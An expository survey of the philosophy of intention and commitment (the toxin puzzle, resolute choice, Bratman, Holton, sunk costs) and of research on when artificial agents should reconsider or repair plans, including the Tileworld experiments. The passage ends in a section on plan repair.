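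Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, just as they can't believe whatever they like. Intentions depend on reasons for acting, and in the toxin puzzle the agent has reasons to intend to drink but none to drink. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention simply by deciding to.

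In most plans, the benefit of intending to act comes from acting. Ana's intention to fill in the form, for example, is useful because it leads her to fill it in. In the toxin case, the agent is rewarded for intending to drink the toxin whether or not she drinks it, so a theory of commitment must explain whether the benefit of intending or the benefit of acting justifies following through.

In a set of lecture notes, *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) shows how the difficulty arises from two plausible principles. Bratman's linking principle is that an agent should not form an intention she believes she should rationally revise when the time comes. The standard view is that what she should do at that time depends on how she then ranks the options. Together, these principles rule out intending to drink the toxin. They also rule out resolving at breakfast to refuse a second drink at a party, if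 the agent knows that once there she will rank having the drink above refusing it. Many philosophers want to allow the party resolution, but they disagree about whether this commits them to the view that drinking the toxin is rational.

### Resolute choice and Gauthier's test

Edward McClennen would drink the toxin. His resolute chooser adopts a plan and sticks to it when doing so follows a beneficial policy. If the illness is as bad as losing $10,000, the resolute chooser ends up with the equivalent of $990,000, while an agent that always decides by future consequences alone ends up with nothing. McClennen sees this as a problem of coordinating a person's earlier and later selves. Bratman had said that plans are valuable partly because they coordinate what one person does at different times. In passages that Bratman quotes, McClennen argues that this reasoning also justifies drinking the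 toxin.

The main objection is that on the afternoon itself, drinking brings only illness. Being disposed to drink pays, but it doesn't follow that drinking is rational. Holton adds that a resolute chooser seems to exercise too little agency when the time comes, like a machine locked into its plan. McClennen also described commitment as a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) objects that the earlier self will be gone when the later one acts, so it can't respond if the later one breaks the bargain.

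David Gauthier proposed a test of when a commitment binds. In a passage that Mintoff quotes, he holds that one should follow through if one expects one's life to go better than it would have gone with no commitment at all. Let P be what the plan has brought so far, F what following through will bring from now on, and N what one would have had without committing. The agent should follow through if

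P + F > N

In the toxin case, 1,000,000 − 10,000 is greater than 0, so the agent should drink. If ten weeks of mowing are as bad as losing twenty dollars, the person who already has thirty dollars should mow.

An unbiased agent looking only ahead would also continue most plans that pass the test. The early steps usually bring a net loss, so P is negative. If N is 0 and P + F is still positive, F must be positive too. The test makes a difference when the commitment has already brought its benefit, or when the agent now values what lies ahead differently.

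It also treats promises and threats differently. Suppose Ana tells her landlord she will sue unless he returns her deposit, which is worth 20 to her, although suing would cost her 25. If he ignores her, suing would leave her 5 worse off than if she had never made the threat, so under Gauthier's test she should not sue. But a landlord who knows she reasons this way can safely ignore the threat. Someone who chose policies in advance by their expected results might sue, if enough landlords gave in to such threats.

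Critics can object that Gauthier compares drinking the toxin with an option that is no longer available. By the afternoon, the agent is a millionaire choosing whether to be ill or well. Gauthier could reply that an agent who was going to choose to stay well would never have intended to drink, and so would not have become a millionaire. That is a good argument for being an agent who drinks, but Sobel would still ask how it creates a reason to swallow the toxin. Mele's *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (1996) criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts of how forming an intention rationally relates to acting on it rationally.

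### Habits of reconsideration

Bratman starts by noting that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan. They notice some things and pass over others, largely out of habit. In his example, someone has decided to go to the theatre rather than a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. The higher price might prompt them to reconsider, but it doesn't require them to. If they came to believe they could not get in at all, they would have to reconsider, because it is irrational to intend to do something one believes is impossible.

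Bratman justifies such habits by their expected long-term effect on how well the agent satisfies its rational desires. If a habit is good enough by this measure and leads the agent not to reconsider a plan, not reconsidering is reasonable. If the original decision was also reasonable, so is acting on it. The theatregoer may therefore reasonably pay the higher price, even if they would have gone to the concert had they reconsidered.

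Good habits save deliberation, and they also make it easier for other people and the agent itself to rely on what the agent will do. People are more willing to arrange lunch with a friend who doesn't have second thoughts about appointments. A writer can justify the early sacrifices involved in writing a book if they know they won't treat every difficulty as an excuse to reopen the decision. Better habits would also help the agent that never began the ten-step task because it doubted it would follow through.

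To answer Smart, Bratman limits when the habits apply. When it is obvious to an agent that reconsidering would be better, even after allowing for the time and effort involved, the agent must reconsider unless it has a special reason to distrust its judgment. On the afternoon after the toxin offer, it is obvious that drinking would be pointless, so the agent should not drink. Bratman concedes to McClennen that a habit of drinking might benefit the agent. But he thinks that someone who justifies her habits by their consequences cannot rationally ignore an overwhelming argument from consequences in a particular case.

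This limit makes the theory weak against temptation. On Sunday, it may seem obvious to Ana that she would do better to go out. The exception for distrust would help her only if she recognises that a dull form and a sunny afternoon distort her judgment.

### Regret and self-government

In 2005 Bratman discussed someone who does reconsider. You value both wine at dinner and working afterwards, and a second glass would spoil the work. Your policy is to have one glass, and you still prefer that pattern overall. But when someone offers you a second glass, you prefer to drink it just this once.

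Bratman thinks there is a presumption in favour of following the policy, even when you reconsider whether to follow it. A clear present preference normally defeats that presumption, because always following the policy would be "policy worship". The dinner is different because you know you would later regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. People who plan their lives identify with how they will see things later, so this expected regret can stop the present preference from overriding the policy.

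As Holton states the resulting no-regret condition, the agent would, at the end of the plan, be glad to have kept to it and would regret not having done so. This distinguishes the dinner case from the toxin case. If you didn't drink the toxin, you would be pleased the next day to find yourself rich and well, so the condition gives you no reason to drink it.

Holton objects to Bratman's no-regret condition with the case of Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara. Yuri vows lasting commitment to whichever of them he is with, and as one vow replaces another, everyone loses trust in him. He needs commitment, and it would clearly be rational for him to keep to one of them. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret either choice, and if he is discontented, he will regret both. Either way, the no-regret condition fails. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self (2010)* also offers a counterexample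 to the condition, and explains commitment in terms of a person's trust in herself.

Bratman's later work offers an answer that could apply to Yuri. Bratman discusses Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and cannot rank one above the other. If he decides to stay and later decides to fight, each choice may express something he values. But by switching he loses some control over his life, because his decisions no longer fit together into one plan. Bratman proposes that people who plan aim, among other things, to govern their own lives over time, and that this aim can favour keeping to an earlier decision.

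Some critics have asked why anyone should care whether their decisions at different times match, since this concern could be a mere liking for tidiness. Bratman replies that self-government is worth wanting in a way that tidiness is not. He accepts that other aims can outweigh self-government, so an agent who wants it may still sometimes give in to temptation and abandon a resolution. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) calls the result a "modest plan conservatism".

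### Not reopening the question

Holton argues that a resolute person need not act against their present judgment (abstracts in Holton, *Bibliography*). Temptation often changes people's beliefs about what is best as well as their desires, and the change is not always irrational. Someone at dinner who reconsiders whether to have a second glass may therefore conclude that drinking it is best, and refusing would then go against their judgment. But it can be rational not to reconsider either what to do or what would be best. If they don't reconsider, they can refuse without going against their judgment, because they haven't formed the new judgment they would have made.

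Holton therefore distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgment. He defines weakness of will as being too ready to revise one's resolutions. On Sunday, Ana had come to think the money was not worth the trouble, so she did not act against her judgment when she stopped. She may still have been weak-willed in Holton's sense, because a dull afternoon was enough to make her reconsider.

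In Holton's theory, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let temptation deflect the first. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. Someone who starts to think that one more drink would be fine may also start to think that tonight is a good night to relax the resolution. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a similar objection to theories that add a second desire instead of a second intention. Extra reasons for resisting may not be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid.

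Holton holds that keeping a resolution also takes a distinct skill or faculty. This could explain how people avoid reopening the question, but not what they should do once they have reopened it. Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that a resolution gives a person a new reason to act, much as a promise does, so it can still be rational to keep it after one's judgment has changed. This is the claim that looked like bootstrapping, and Sun replies to that charge. But people can usually release themselves from promises to themselves, which is a difficulty for the comparison. Kavka notes that such a promise would help win the million only for someone who takes pride in never releasing themselves from one.

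### The step that costs 4

The agent in the two-step task has paid 1 and now faces a step costing 4 for a reward of 7. It halves later benefits, so it counts the reward as 3.5. Each view implies the following, assuming the agent resolved at the start to finish.

| View | What it should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The present ranking decides | Quit | 4 is more than 3.5 |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Finish | Keeping the resolution gains 2 overall, and quitting loses 1 |
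| Gauthier's test | Finish | 7 − 5 = 2, which is better than never having begun |
| Bratman's habits | Finish, unless it is obvious that quitting is better | Nothing has changed that should prompt a review |
| Bratman's no-regret condition | Finish, if it would be glad afterwards | It would later regret having lost 1 instead of gaining 2 |
| Holton's theory | Finish without reopening the question | Temptation has shifted its ranking |

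Gauthier's answer depends on measuring how well the agent's life goes without the bias. By the agent's valuation midway through the plan, finishing is worth 3.5 − 4 = −0.5 even before counting the first step, so finishing fails the test. Bratman's answer depends on whether the agent knows about its bias. The sophisticated agent does, so it has a special reason to distrust its preference for quitting. The naive agent lacks that reason, and if quitting seems obviously better to it, the limit on Bratman's habits requires it to reconsider the plan.

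If the sophisticated agent could rely on itself to follow any of these theories to the end, it would begin the task and gain 2 without paying for a commitment device. But even if finishing would be rational, the agent may not be able to make itself finish.

### Do past intentions have any authority?

On a time-slice theory of rationality, a past intention has no authority of its own. Tenenbaum defines such theories as those on which only the attitudes an agent has when acting matter in assessing the action. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend such views. For Hedden, a person's own attitudes at other times have the same standing as other people's attitudes. One motive for the view is that what a person should do now should not depend on past facts they can no longer recall. Another is that it should not depend on hard questions about personal identity, such as which earlier person one is if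 someone has been copied.

A past decision can still matter on this view. Ana could treat Saturday's decision as evidence about whether the claim is worth the trouble, as she would treat advice from a well-informed friend. She should also count anything the decision has changed, such as the papers she now has or a friend who is relying on her. But if she still prefers to go out after weighing all this, having decided otherwise on Saturday gives her no further reason to stay in. In the two-step task, the agent that truly prefers quitting in the middle should quit, even though its choices together leave it worse off.

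Sartre's young man is a hard case for this position. Each time he changes his mind he may be choosing reasonably, yet he may end up neither looking after his mother nor doing much for the Free French. A defender of time-slice rationality can say that this is bad luck or bad planning, and that at each moment he should consider what he would later lose by switching. Bratman thinks this description leaves out whether the man is directing his own life.

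Tenenbaum agrees that rationality extends over time, but denies that intentions for the future need rules of their own. His basic unit is an action that takes time and has gaps in it. A baker who stops to listen to the radio is still baking a cake, which is why they would turn down a friend who asked for help moving house. On this account, they must take sufficient means to bake the cake and must not pursue anything incompatible with baking it. Bratman makes these demands of plans, and Tenenbaum derives them from what it is to pursue an end. In *Minimalism about Intention*, he therefore wants to give intentions a much smaller part in the theory of rationality and actions a larger one.

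People often lack the judgment to manage a long project without help. A novelist might therefore adopt what Tenenbaum calls an intermediate policy, such as writing 2,000 words a week. A stricter policy makes it harder to neglect the novel but leaves less room for everything else.

Under his theory, an agent can avoid breaking any rule by giving up its end. Tenenbaum imagines two cowards seeking the Holy Grail who learn that a ferocious rabbit guards the way. Sticker keeps the goal but never gets past the rabbit, so he fails to take the means to his end. Shifter decides that she never needed the Grail and goes home. She has broken no rule, even if she drops every goal as soon as it becomes dangerous. Tenenbaum says that she still falls short of ideal rationality, because cowardice limits her power to pursue whatever ends she might have.

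The agent partway through the two-step task is in a similar position. It must take the second step if it is still pursuing the reward and this is its last chance. It violates no principle by giving up the reward, though an agent that does this whenever a step becomes hard has a defect like Shifter's. A planning theorist may find this verdict too lenient, since dropping the goal was the mistake that commitment was supposed to prevent.

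### Giving weight to the past

Under the textbook rule on sunk costs, the effort Ana has already put in gives her no reason to finish. Thomas Kelly disagrees. As Bratman reports his argument, it can be sensible to want to redeem one's earlier actions, so that they will not have been in vain. This concern is about the past, but the agent can satisfy it only through what she does next.

To see what difference this makes, return to the case in which Ana has only collected her papers when she learns that the landlord is nearly insolvent, so that going on is worth −2. Suppose it is also worth v to her that Saturday's work should not have been wasted, and that only success, which has a 0.3 chance, would redeem it. Going on is then worth

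−2 + 0.3v

which is positive only if v is more than about 6.7. Saturday's work cost her only 4. Even someone who cares about redeeming the past should often abandon a failing plan, because carrying on may waste the new effort as well.

The same concern can help an agent partway through the two-step task. If redeeming the first step is worth v, and the agent halves this value along with the reward, it will finish when ½ × (7 + v) is at least 4. This requires v to be at least 1, which equals the cost of the first step.

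An economist could accept Kelly's point and keep Bellman's equation by including the agent's history in the description of its present state. The dispute is then about what an agent may reasonably value, not about how to calculate. But one could then excuse any waste of money by saying the person wanted to redeem what they had spent. Someone who would endorse that wish on reflection has a better defence than someone who merely finds it hard to stop. Bratman notes that Kelly's idea can't justify commitment in general, because a person who resolved this morning to drink little tonight may have done nothing yet that needs redeeming.

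Ryan Doody defends honouring sunk costs on social grounds. People need others to see them as good partners, so it can be reasonable to want one's conduct over time to make sense and not to reveal that one's plans have gone wrong. Finishing a project can help with this. If the benefit is a better reputation, it lies in the future, so the textbook rule already counts it. If a step costing 8 would complete a project worth 7, finishing is worthwhile only if protecting one's reputation is worth more than 1. This reason also weakens if nobody would learn that one had quit, whereas Kelly's does not.

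### When deliberation is costly or unreliable

Much of this disagreement disappears when an agent has good reason not to trust a fresh judgment. Suppose one of two options is better, with nothing else to favour either, and that Ana's judgment is right 80% of the time on Saturdays but only 60% of the time when she is tired on Sundays. If her errors are independent and the two judgments conflict, the chance that Saturday's is right is

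(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

A time-slice theorist can tell her to follow Saturday's judgment because it is the better evidence. Bratman's exception for distrust supports the same choice, and Holton would advise her not to reopen the question in that state. If she learns something on Sunday that makes her new judgment 90% reliable, the chance that Saturday's is right falls to about 0.31, and a time-slice theorist would tell her to change plans. Bratman would also have her reconsider if the advantage of doing so became obvious.

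The time and effort needed to deliberate again can also justify keeping to a plan, even if one accepts Davidson's view of intentions. Reopening one decision may mean revising others that depend on it, which takes more work. An agent that carries on to avoid this work, as Rosie did with the slightly worse tube, does not have to believe that its earlier decision created a reason to carry on.

Bratman suggests that McClennen's approach may suit the design of artificial agents. Designers can choose whatever habits of reconsideration work best in the long run, including habits that sometimes keep a machine to a plan when it would obviously do better to stop. They do not have to justify each of its actions separately, so Smart's objection does not arise for them. But a machine that can ask whether its habits and its current action are each justified is what Bratman calls a reflective agent, and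 it faces the same conflict as a person.

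## How often should an agent reconsider its plan?

The designer of an agent needs to know when it should reconsider its plan. Reviewing the plan takes time and may not change it, but an agent that skips a review may keep pursuing a target that has gone. *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes the ideal agent as one that deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. Like Rosie, a real agent cannot know the result beforehand, so it has to rely on cues such as the time since its last review or a change it has noticed.

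The simplest rule is to review the plan every k steps. Suppose a robot is walking towards a target that has a small chance h of disappearing at each step, and that it can discover this only by stopping to review. Each review takes as long as c steps. Reviews then cost c/k for every step walked, and after the target disappears the robot walks on for about k/2 steps before finding out. Its total loss per step is roughly

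c/k + hk/2

which is smallest when k = √(2c/h). If a review takes 4 steps and the chance of disappearance is 1 in 200, the robot should review every 40 steps, with a loss of about 0.2. If targets last four times as long, it should review every 80 steps. If a review takes only 1 step, it should review every 20. Moderate errors in choosing k do little harm, since halving or doubling the best interval raises the loss only from 0.2 to 0.25. Reviewing after every step is far worse, because the robot then spends four fifths of its time thinking.

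### Tileworld

To study such choices by experiment, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated robot and world, where the world changes while the robot is thinking (*Introducing the Tileworld*). The world is a grid with holes, loose tiles and obstacles. The robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes to fill them, and holes appear and disappear at random. The philosopher Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the grid stands for an office where a robot delivers messages.

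One version of the robot simply picks the hole worth the most points. A more careful version also considers the walking involved and picks the hole with the highest value of

LV(h) = score(h) / (dist(a, h) + 2·dist(h, t₁) + … + 2·dist(h, tₙ))

where a is the robot and t₁ to tₙ are the tiles it needs to fill hole h. Once it has picked a hole, it considers switching only if another hole's score is higher by more than a threshold v. This is a simple form of the filter override in Rosie's design.

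Suppose the robot is heading for a hole worth 12 points that is 4 steps away, and the two tiles it needs are 2 and 3 steps from the hole. The hole's likely value is 12/(4 + 4 + 6), or about 0.86. Then a hole worth 15 points appears 10 steps away, with both of its tiles 5 steps from it, so its likely value is 15/30 = 0.5. The new hole is worth 3 points more than the first. If the threshold v is 2, that difference is enough to make the robot stop and compare the holes' likely values, and it then keeps heading for the first hole. If v is 5, the robot keeps going without making the comparison. If v is minus infinity, the robot is fully cautious and stops to consider every new hole.

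### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler grid to measure how much commitment helps. They left out the tiles, so an agent scored by walking onto a hole. The agent always knew where every hole was, without using any resources to find out. Its plans were always correct, but each covered the route to only one hole.

The experiments measured an agent's effectiveness as the points it scored divided by the points it could in principle have scored. Across repeated games, they varied how long the agent took to make a plan and how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed. They compared a cautious agent that made a new plan after every step, one that did so after every four steps, and a bold agent that waited until it had finished its current plan.

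The time lost to caution is easy to calculate when nothing changes. Here is how long each agent would take to reach a hole 10 steps away if each step takes one unit of time.

| Agent | Plans it makes | Time if planning takes 4 | Time if planning takes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replans after every step | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Replans after every 4 steps | 3 | 22 | 13 |
| Replans at the end of the plan | 1 | 14 | 11 |

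In the experiments, bold agents did better when planning was slow. They lost this advantage when planning was quick and the world changed fast, because a cautious agent then lost little time by planning and noticed sooner that its hole had disappeared. Cariani reads the results as showing that cautious agents do best in a world that changes very fast.

Kinny and Georgeff then let the bold agent respond to particular events. One version followed its plan to the end unless its target hole disappeared, in which case it made a new plan. This version did better than the plain bold agent throughout. It could see without spending any time that the hole had gone, so it didn't need regular reviews.

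Replanning whenever a new hole appeared was less successful, and usually did worse than ignoring all change. Most new holes are no better than the current target. On a grid of 20 by 20 squares where diagonal moves count as one step, only about a fifth of the squares are within 4 steps of an agent near the middle. If the agent's target is 5 steps away and a hole appears at random, replanning will get it to a hole sooner only about one time in five, but planning takes time in every case.

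### Choosing which events matter

A robot in a building may have no event as clear as a vanished hole to prompt reconsideration. Parsons and colleagues describe Milou, a simulated robot that has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. Ten times a second, its steering system rates from 0 to 1 how far Milou has achieved its current intention and how suitable its current route is. A separate part of the program reconsiders Milou's intentions when the first rating rises or the second drops.

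Milou sets out for room A and finds the main door closed. The steering system switches to a route through a cluttered corridor, and the suitability score drops to about 0.2. Milou reviews its intentions and goes to room B first, in case someone opens the door in the meantime. When it returns, the door is still closed and the score drops again. Milou reviews its intentions again, finds no alternative, and takes the corridor. Much the same information triggered both reviews, but only the first changed the plan.

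The programmers also built in a short delay so that the steering system could try to solve a problem before the problem triggered a review. They had not yet found a way for Milou to respond to new opportunities. If someone opened a door that offered a shortcut, Milou would not reconsider, because the suitability of its current route would not fall.

An agent may also fail to react because it relies on an outdated fact in its memory. Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, discuss a program that flies a simulated military aircraft. The program counts the planes nearby, finds that the enemy has more, and chooses a defensive attack. An enemy plane then flees. The numbers are now equal, so the program should switch to an offensive attack, but it still has the old count in memory and continues with the defensive one.

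A programmer could write a rule for every change that should make the pilot count again, but the pilot's knowledge covers more than 450 subtasks, some nested more than ten deep. Wray and Laird want the program's basic design to handle these changes instead. The agent records which facts led it to begin a subtask and removes the subtask when one of those facts no longer holds. This works well when bad news undermines a plan's assumptions, but it can miss a better opportunity that arises while all the assumptions still hold.

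### Repeating the experiments in a richer world

In the original Tileworld, the agent's top-level goals were all of one type, and the score for a hole did not depend on how the agent filled it. Pollack acknowledges in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that this left the agent very little to deliberate about. In a later version, the agent also had to keep itself fueled and could stockpile tiles at certain places. It scored more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, and it could carry several tiles at once, though this used fuel faster.

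Pollack repeated Kinny and Georgeff's comparison in this world with a filter closer to Bratman's original idea. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, each the time the agent takes to move one square. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it perceived.

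More committed agents generally did better, though the difference was not enormous and performance levelled off at both high and low levels of commitment. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed grew as the world changed faster, peaked and then shrank, but it never became negative in the range she tested.

Pollack attributes this pattern to two opposing effects. In a slow world, the filter has few options to block, and the agent usually has enough time to consider them all. As the world speeds up, options appear more often and the agent has less time to consider them, so filtering saves more. But in a very fast world, the agent completes only a few tasks, and missing a good opportunity matters more. The difference between the two agents was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Scores varied widely in the slowest world because the agent could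 sometimes complete every task, and both agents did badly in the fastest.

Even the richer grid tests only some of the reasons for commitment. In Kinny and Georgeff's version, a cautious agent loses time by reconsidering, but it never misjudges a hole, so it cannot quit a good task because of a bad estimate, and it has no present bias. Commitment may therefore be worth more to someone like Ana, whose judgment varies with her mood. No one relies on the agents, either, and on the simple grid each hole is a separate task, so dropping one for another does not upset a larger plan. *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* also criticizes Tileworld for having only a limited number of features that researchers can easily isolate and measure.

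### Treating deliberation as an action

Kinny and Georgeff fixed each agent's policy before the game began. An agent that does not know in advance how fast its surroundings will change would do better to adjust its policy as it goes. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) proposed a way to do this. It adapted Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 idea of treating deliberation as one more action and estimating whether it is worth the time it takes.

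Let a₀ be the next step of the agent's current plan and a₁ the step it would take after a piece of deliberation d. The value of the deliberation is

V(d) = [U(a₁) − U(a₀)] − TC(|d|)

where U is the agent's estimate of how good the result of an action will be, leaving time aside, |d| is the length of the deliberation and TC is the cost of that much time. The agent deliberates if V(d) is positive and otherwise takes the next step of its plan. The part in brackets is zero whenever deliberation would leave the next step unchanged.

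The agent does not know a₁ before it deliberates, so it has to use averages. Suppose it is near the middle of a grid of 20 by 20 squares, its target is 5 steps away, and two new holes have appeared at random since it last made a plan. There is a 36% chance that at least one of them is nearer than the target. On average, including cases where neither is nearer, a new plan would bring the agent to a hole about 0.76 steps sooner. If planning takes as long as one step, the value of deliberating is 0.76 − 1 = −0.24, and the agent should carry on. If planning takes half that time, the value is 0.26, and the agent should stop to plan.

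Even this calculation becomes impractical if the agent has to consider every possible sequence of deliberation steps. Russell and Wefald therefore make two simplifying assumptions. The agent considers only single steps of deliberation and picks whichever seems to have the highest immediate benefit. It also values each step as though it would act immediately afterwards. Schut and Wooldridge simplify further by allowing only one kind of deliberation, a full review of the agent's intentions.

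For Tileworld they replace the calculation with a shortcut. The agent carries on if

distance to its target < average distance to a square / number of new holes

and otherwise reviews its plan. It does not know where the new holes are, or exactly when they appeared, but it knows how often they appear and can estimate their number. In the example, the average distance from the agent to a square is about 6.7 steps. With one new hole the agent carries on, since 5 is less than 6.7. With two it reviews its plan, since 5 is more than 3.3. In a corner of the grid, where the average distance is about 12.8, it would carry on after two new holes and stop after three.

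An agent using the shortcut would therefore review its plan after two new holes appear, but one using the fuller calculation would not if planning took one step. One reason is that dividing by the number of holes underestimates the distance to the nearest one, which for two random holes averages 5.3 steps, not 3.3. The shortcut also leaves out planning time, and Cariani adds that it leaves out how much each hole is worth.

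### How the adaptive agent performed

Schut and Wooldridge compared an agent using this shortcut with a bold agent and a cautious one. They varied the world's speed from 1 to 80 ticks per agent step, and planning time from 0 to 4. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks, so at the highest speed it lasted only 3 to 12 agent steps.

When planning was free, the adaptive agent did best at every speed. The bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds, but the cautious one overtook it at a speed of about 28. Schut and Wooldridge find this natural, because it makes sense to stick to a plan when little is likely to change. But that alone does not explain why free reviews would hurt an agent in a slow world. One possible reason is that these agents always head for the nearest hole and never plan a tour, so changing targets often may give them a worse overall route.

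As planning became slower, the adaptive agent's effectiveness came close to the bold agent's. When planning took 4 units of time, the two scored about the same, but the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. That is an advantage if moving uses fuel. If only the score matters, the experiments give little reason to prefer the adaptive agent when planning is slow.

The adaptive agent reviewed its plans more often in faster worlds, as one would expect. It also reviewed them more often when planning was slower, which is harder to justify. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen while the agent is planning, so the new plan is soon out of date. But slower planning also makes every review take longer, and the shortcut does not account for that time. Schut and Wooldridge also gave the agent the fixed rates at which holes appear and disappear, which an agent in an unfamiliar world would have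 to learn.

All these experiments compare one strategy with another, so they cannot show how far the best of them falls short of the ideal. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to find out by calculating the best action for every possible state of the simplified grid, using Bellman's method. On a grid of n by n squares there are n² places where the agent could be, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

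n² × 2^(n²)

A 4 by 4 grid has about a million states, and a 7 by 7 grid has more than 10¹⁶, so computing the exact answer was infeasible for any grid large enough to be interesting.

Simari and Parsons turned to approximations. Some considered only the nearest one, two or three holes, and another combined exact solutions for four small grids around the agent. On a 7 by 7 grid, these approximations did better than Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent, so the adaptive agent must have been playing less than optimally. On a 20 by 20 grid, the adaptive agent did better. Forming intentions and sometimes reviewing them can therefore be a good policy for a large problem even when it is clearly not the best one for a small problem.

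### Deciding whether to decide

Estimating the value of deliberation also takes time. An agent that applied Russell and Wefald's principle to everything would first have to ask whether the estimate was worth making, then whether that question was worth asking, and so on, so it would never act. Parsons and colleagues encounter the same problem with Milou, whose best policy for reviewing its plans depends on its surroundings. A higher process could choose that policy, and a still higher one could choose how to run that process, producing what the paper calls a "tower of meta-controllers".

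An agent deciding whether to review its plan can stop early because the possible savings shrink at each level of checking. Suppose a full review uses 4 units of utility, and one time in five it leads to a change that adds 15. An agent that reviews its plan on every occasion loses 1 unit on average, since 15/5 − 4 = −1. A perfect check that picked out only the useful reviews would bring an average gain of (15 − 4)/5 = 2.2 before subtracting the utility used by the check itself, so the check is worth having if it uses less than 2.2.

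Now suppose the check costs 0.5. A second check, to decide when to run the first, could save at most 0.5 on the four occasions in five when no review is needed. The average saving is therefore at most 0.4, and the second check must cost less than that to be worth running. A third could save at most four fifths of the second's cost. If the lower checks are unreliable, a higher one might also correct their mistakes, but improving the first check will usually help the agent more than adding levels.

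At some level, then, the agent has to follow a rule without asking whether to apply it. A designer can still test the rule in simulations beforehand, and the agent could occasionally revise it when it has time to spare. Schut and Wooldridge's shortcut is such a rule, since applying it takes one division and one comparison. Cariani doubts that it should count as reasoning about reasoning, because the agent is only running a simple test on its surroundings. He finds this closer to Bratman's habits of reconsideration.

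### Checking only what is cheap to check

Cariani's own proposal starts from the requirement that an override must take much less effort than the deliberation it may trigger. An agent could reopen its plan whenever an alternative seemed sufficiently better overall, but working out how good an option is overall is most of deliberation. A fixed schedule of reviews takes little effort but doesn't depend on what has changed.

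He suggests that the agent compare options on one dimension at a time. The value of an option depends on several factors, which he calls its determinants, such as a hole's points and its distance. Some of these the agent knows, or can estimate reliably, at almost no cost. Writing dᵢ for the value on one such dimension, the agent should reconsider if, for at least one i,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

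where τᵢ is a threshold for that dimension. The agent compares an alternative only with whatever it has already decided on the same question. A new hole therefore competes with the hole it is heading for and leaves its other plans alone.

This works well when an important difference shows up on a single dimension. Suppose an agent is heading for a hole worth 3 points, and its threshold is a difference of 3 points. If another hole appears at about the same distance, the agent ignores it if it is worth 5 points but reconsiders if it is worth 7. It may still keep its original target after comparing the routes.

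The rule can also handle less obvious goals if the designer thinks to include the right dimension. Cariani considers an agent that wants to reach a fixed total as soon as possible. Suppose it needs one more point and is heading for a hole worth 5 points that is 8 steps away, when a hole worth 1 point appears 6 steps away. The new hole is worth less, and a saving of 2 steps may be below the threshold for distance, so the agent could ignore the quickest way to reach its total. Cariani solves this by making progress towards the total a separate dimension.

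A harder case is an alternative that is moderately better in several ways. Suppose the thresholds are 3 points and 4 steps. The agent is heading for a hole worth 4 points that is 6 steps away, and a hole worth 6 points appears 3 steps away. The new hole offers three times as many points per step, but it is better by only 2 points and 3 steps, so neither difference triggers a review. The designer could add points per step as another dimension, which would take little computation to check on a grid. But a richer task may have very many such combinations, and checking them all would come close to full deliberation.

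The agent may also know too little about an alternative to compare it with its current plan. In one of Cariani's variations on Tileworld, the agent can see how many points a hole is worth only from nearby, so a very valuable hole on the far side of the grid would not make it reconsider. Cariani accepts this because an agent that stopped to investigate every unknown option would lose the stability that intentions are meant to provide.

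The rule could even have reopened Ana's plan on Sunday. It is very easy to judge how pleasant an afternoon will be, and on that dimension a walk in the sun is much better than filling in a form. The value of getting the deposit back takes more thought, because it depends on the landlord, the clerk and what she will need the money for. An override based only on easy judgments may therefore respond most readily to temptation. Each dimension has its own threshold, so a designer could set the one for immediate comfort very high, but would first have to know that the agent's judgment tends to fail there. Cariani has not yet tested his rule against the others, and he calls for simulations in Tileworld and elsewhere to do this.

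## When should a broken plan be repaired, replaced or given up?

A review sometimes shows that a plan can no longer work. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), this usually happens because an outside event or another agent's action has removed a condition that a later step requires. The agent can repair the plan by changing the damaged part and keeping the rest. It can replan by making a new plan for the same goal from its current situation. Or it can abandon the goal. A traveller whose flight to Japan is cancelled can book another flight, plan a different trip to Japan, or stay at home.

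### Does repair save work?

Repairing a plan is not guaranteed to take less work than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler (1995) showed this in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* for tasks described by a list of facts and a list of actions, where each action requires some facts to hold and changes others. In the worst case, modifying an old plan is at least as hard as finding a new one, even if the new goal differs from the old by a single fact. A small change in the goal may require a completely different plan, in which case the old one doesn't help.

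Repair can be harder than replanning if the agent must keep as many of its old steps as possible. For some tasks, a fast method can find a plan, but finding one that keeps a given number of old steps is NP-hard. A planner that starts from scratch can stop at the first plan that works, while one that must preserve the old plan has to keep searching for one closer to the old plan.

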